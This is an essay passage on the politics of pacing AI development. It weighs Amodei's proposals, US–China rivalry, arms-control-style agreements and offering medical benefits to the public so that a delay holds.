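A medical concession doesn't change what a company earns by launching first, or a government's fear that a rival will. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei himself insists China must not overtake the United States, and that he supports limits on the chips China can buy.

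The original proposal to placate AI builders suggested finding out what they want by reading company mission statements and researchers' public comments, and by running surveys. Amodei's essays are one such source. He began as a biologist looking for treatments and has survived an early cancer, so his medical motive is probably real. Yet he wants a slowdown that preserves companies' "commercial advantage" and America's lead, and he doesn't ask for more medicine in return.

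Others in the industry may have motives that neither medicine nor a treaty addresses. An article by Sanders, summarised by Інше ТВ, quotes Sam Altman writing in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. It also quotes Elon Musk comparing humanity to a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). Sanders picked those remarks to alarm his readers, so they are poor evidence of how most AI developers think.

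A binding limit on their rivals is the concession most likely to work for companies and governments. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate AI together so that neither has to fear the other is cutting corners. China, which is behind, would gain from a deal that kept the two countries level. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, China would be asked to slow down while its access to chips stayed restricted, and Chinese critics dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook".

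The AI companies might not remain parties to the bargain. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that really believed superintelligence was so dangerous would take over the companies. Officials would then control the launch date, and they might care more than shareholders do about medicine for voters.

Concessions to the public would therefore come after an agreement between rivals, to help it last. If the United States slowed down alone, a competitor could launch first, and people alive today would bear the risk whatever they had been promised. If the United States and China agreed to a ten-year delay, the agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. A candidate could campaign on ending it because voters' parents were dying. That would be harder if those parents were already getting better treatment and the delay had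 a set end date.
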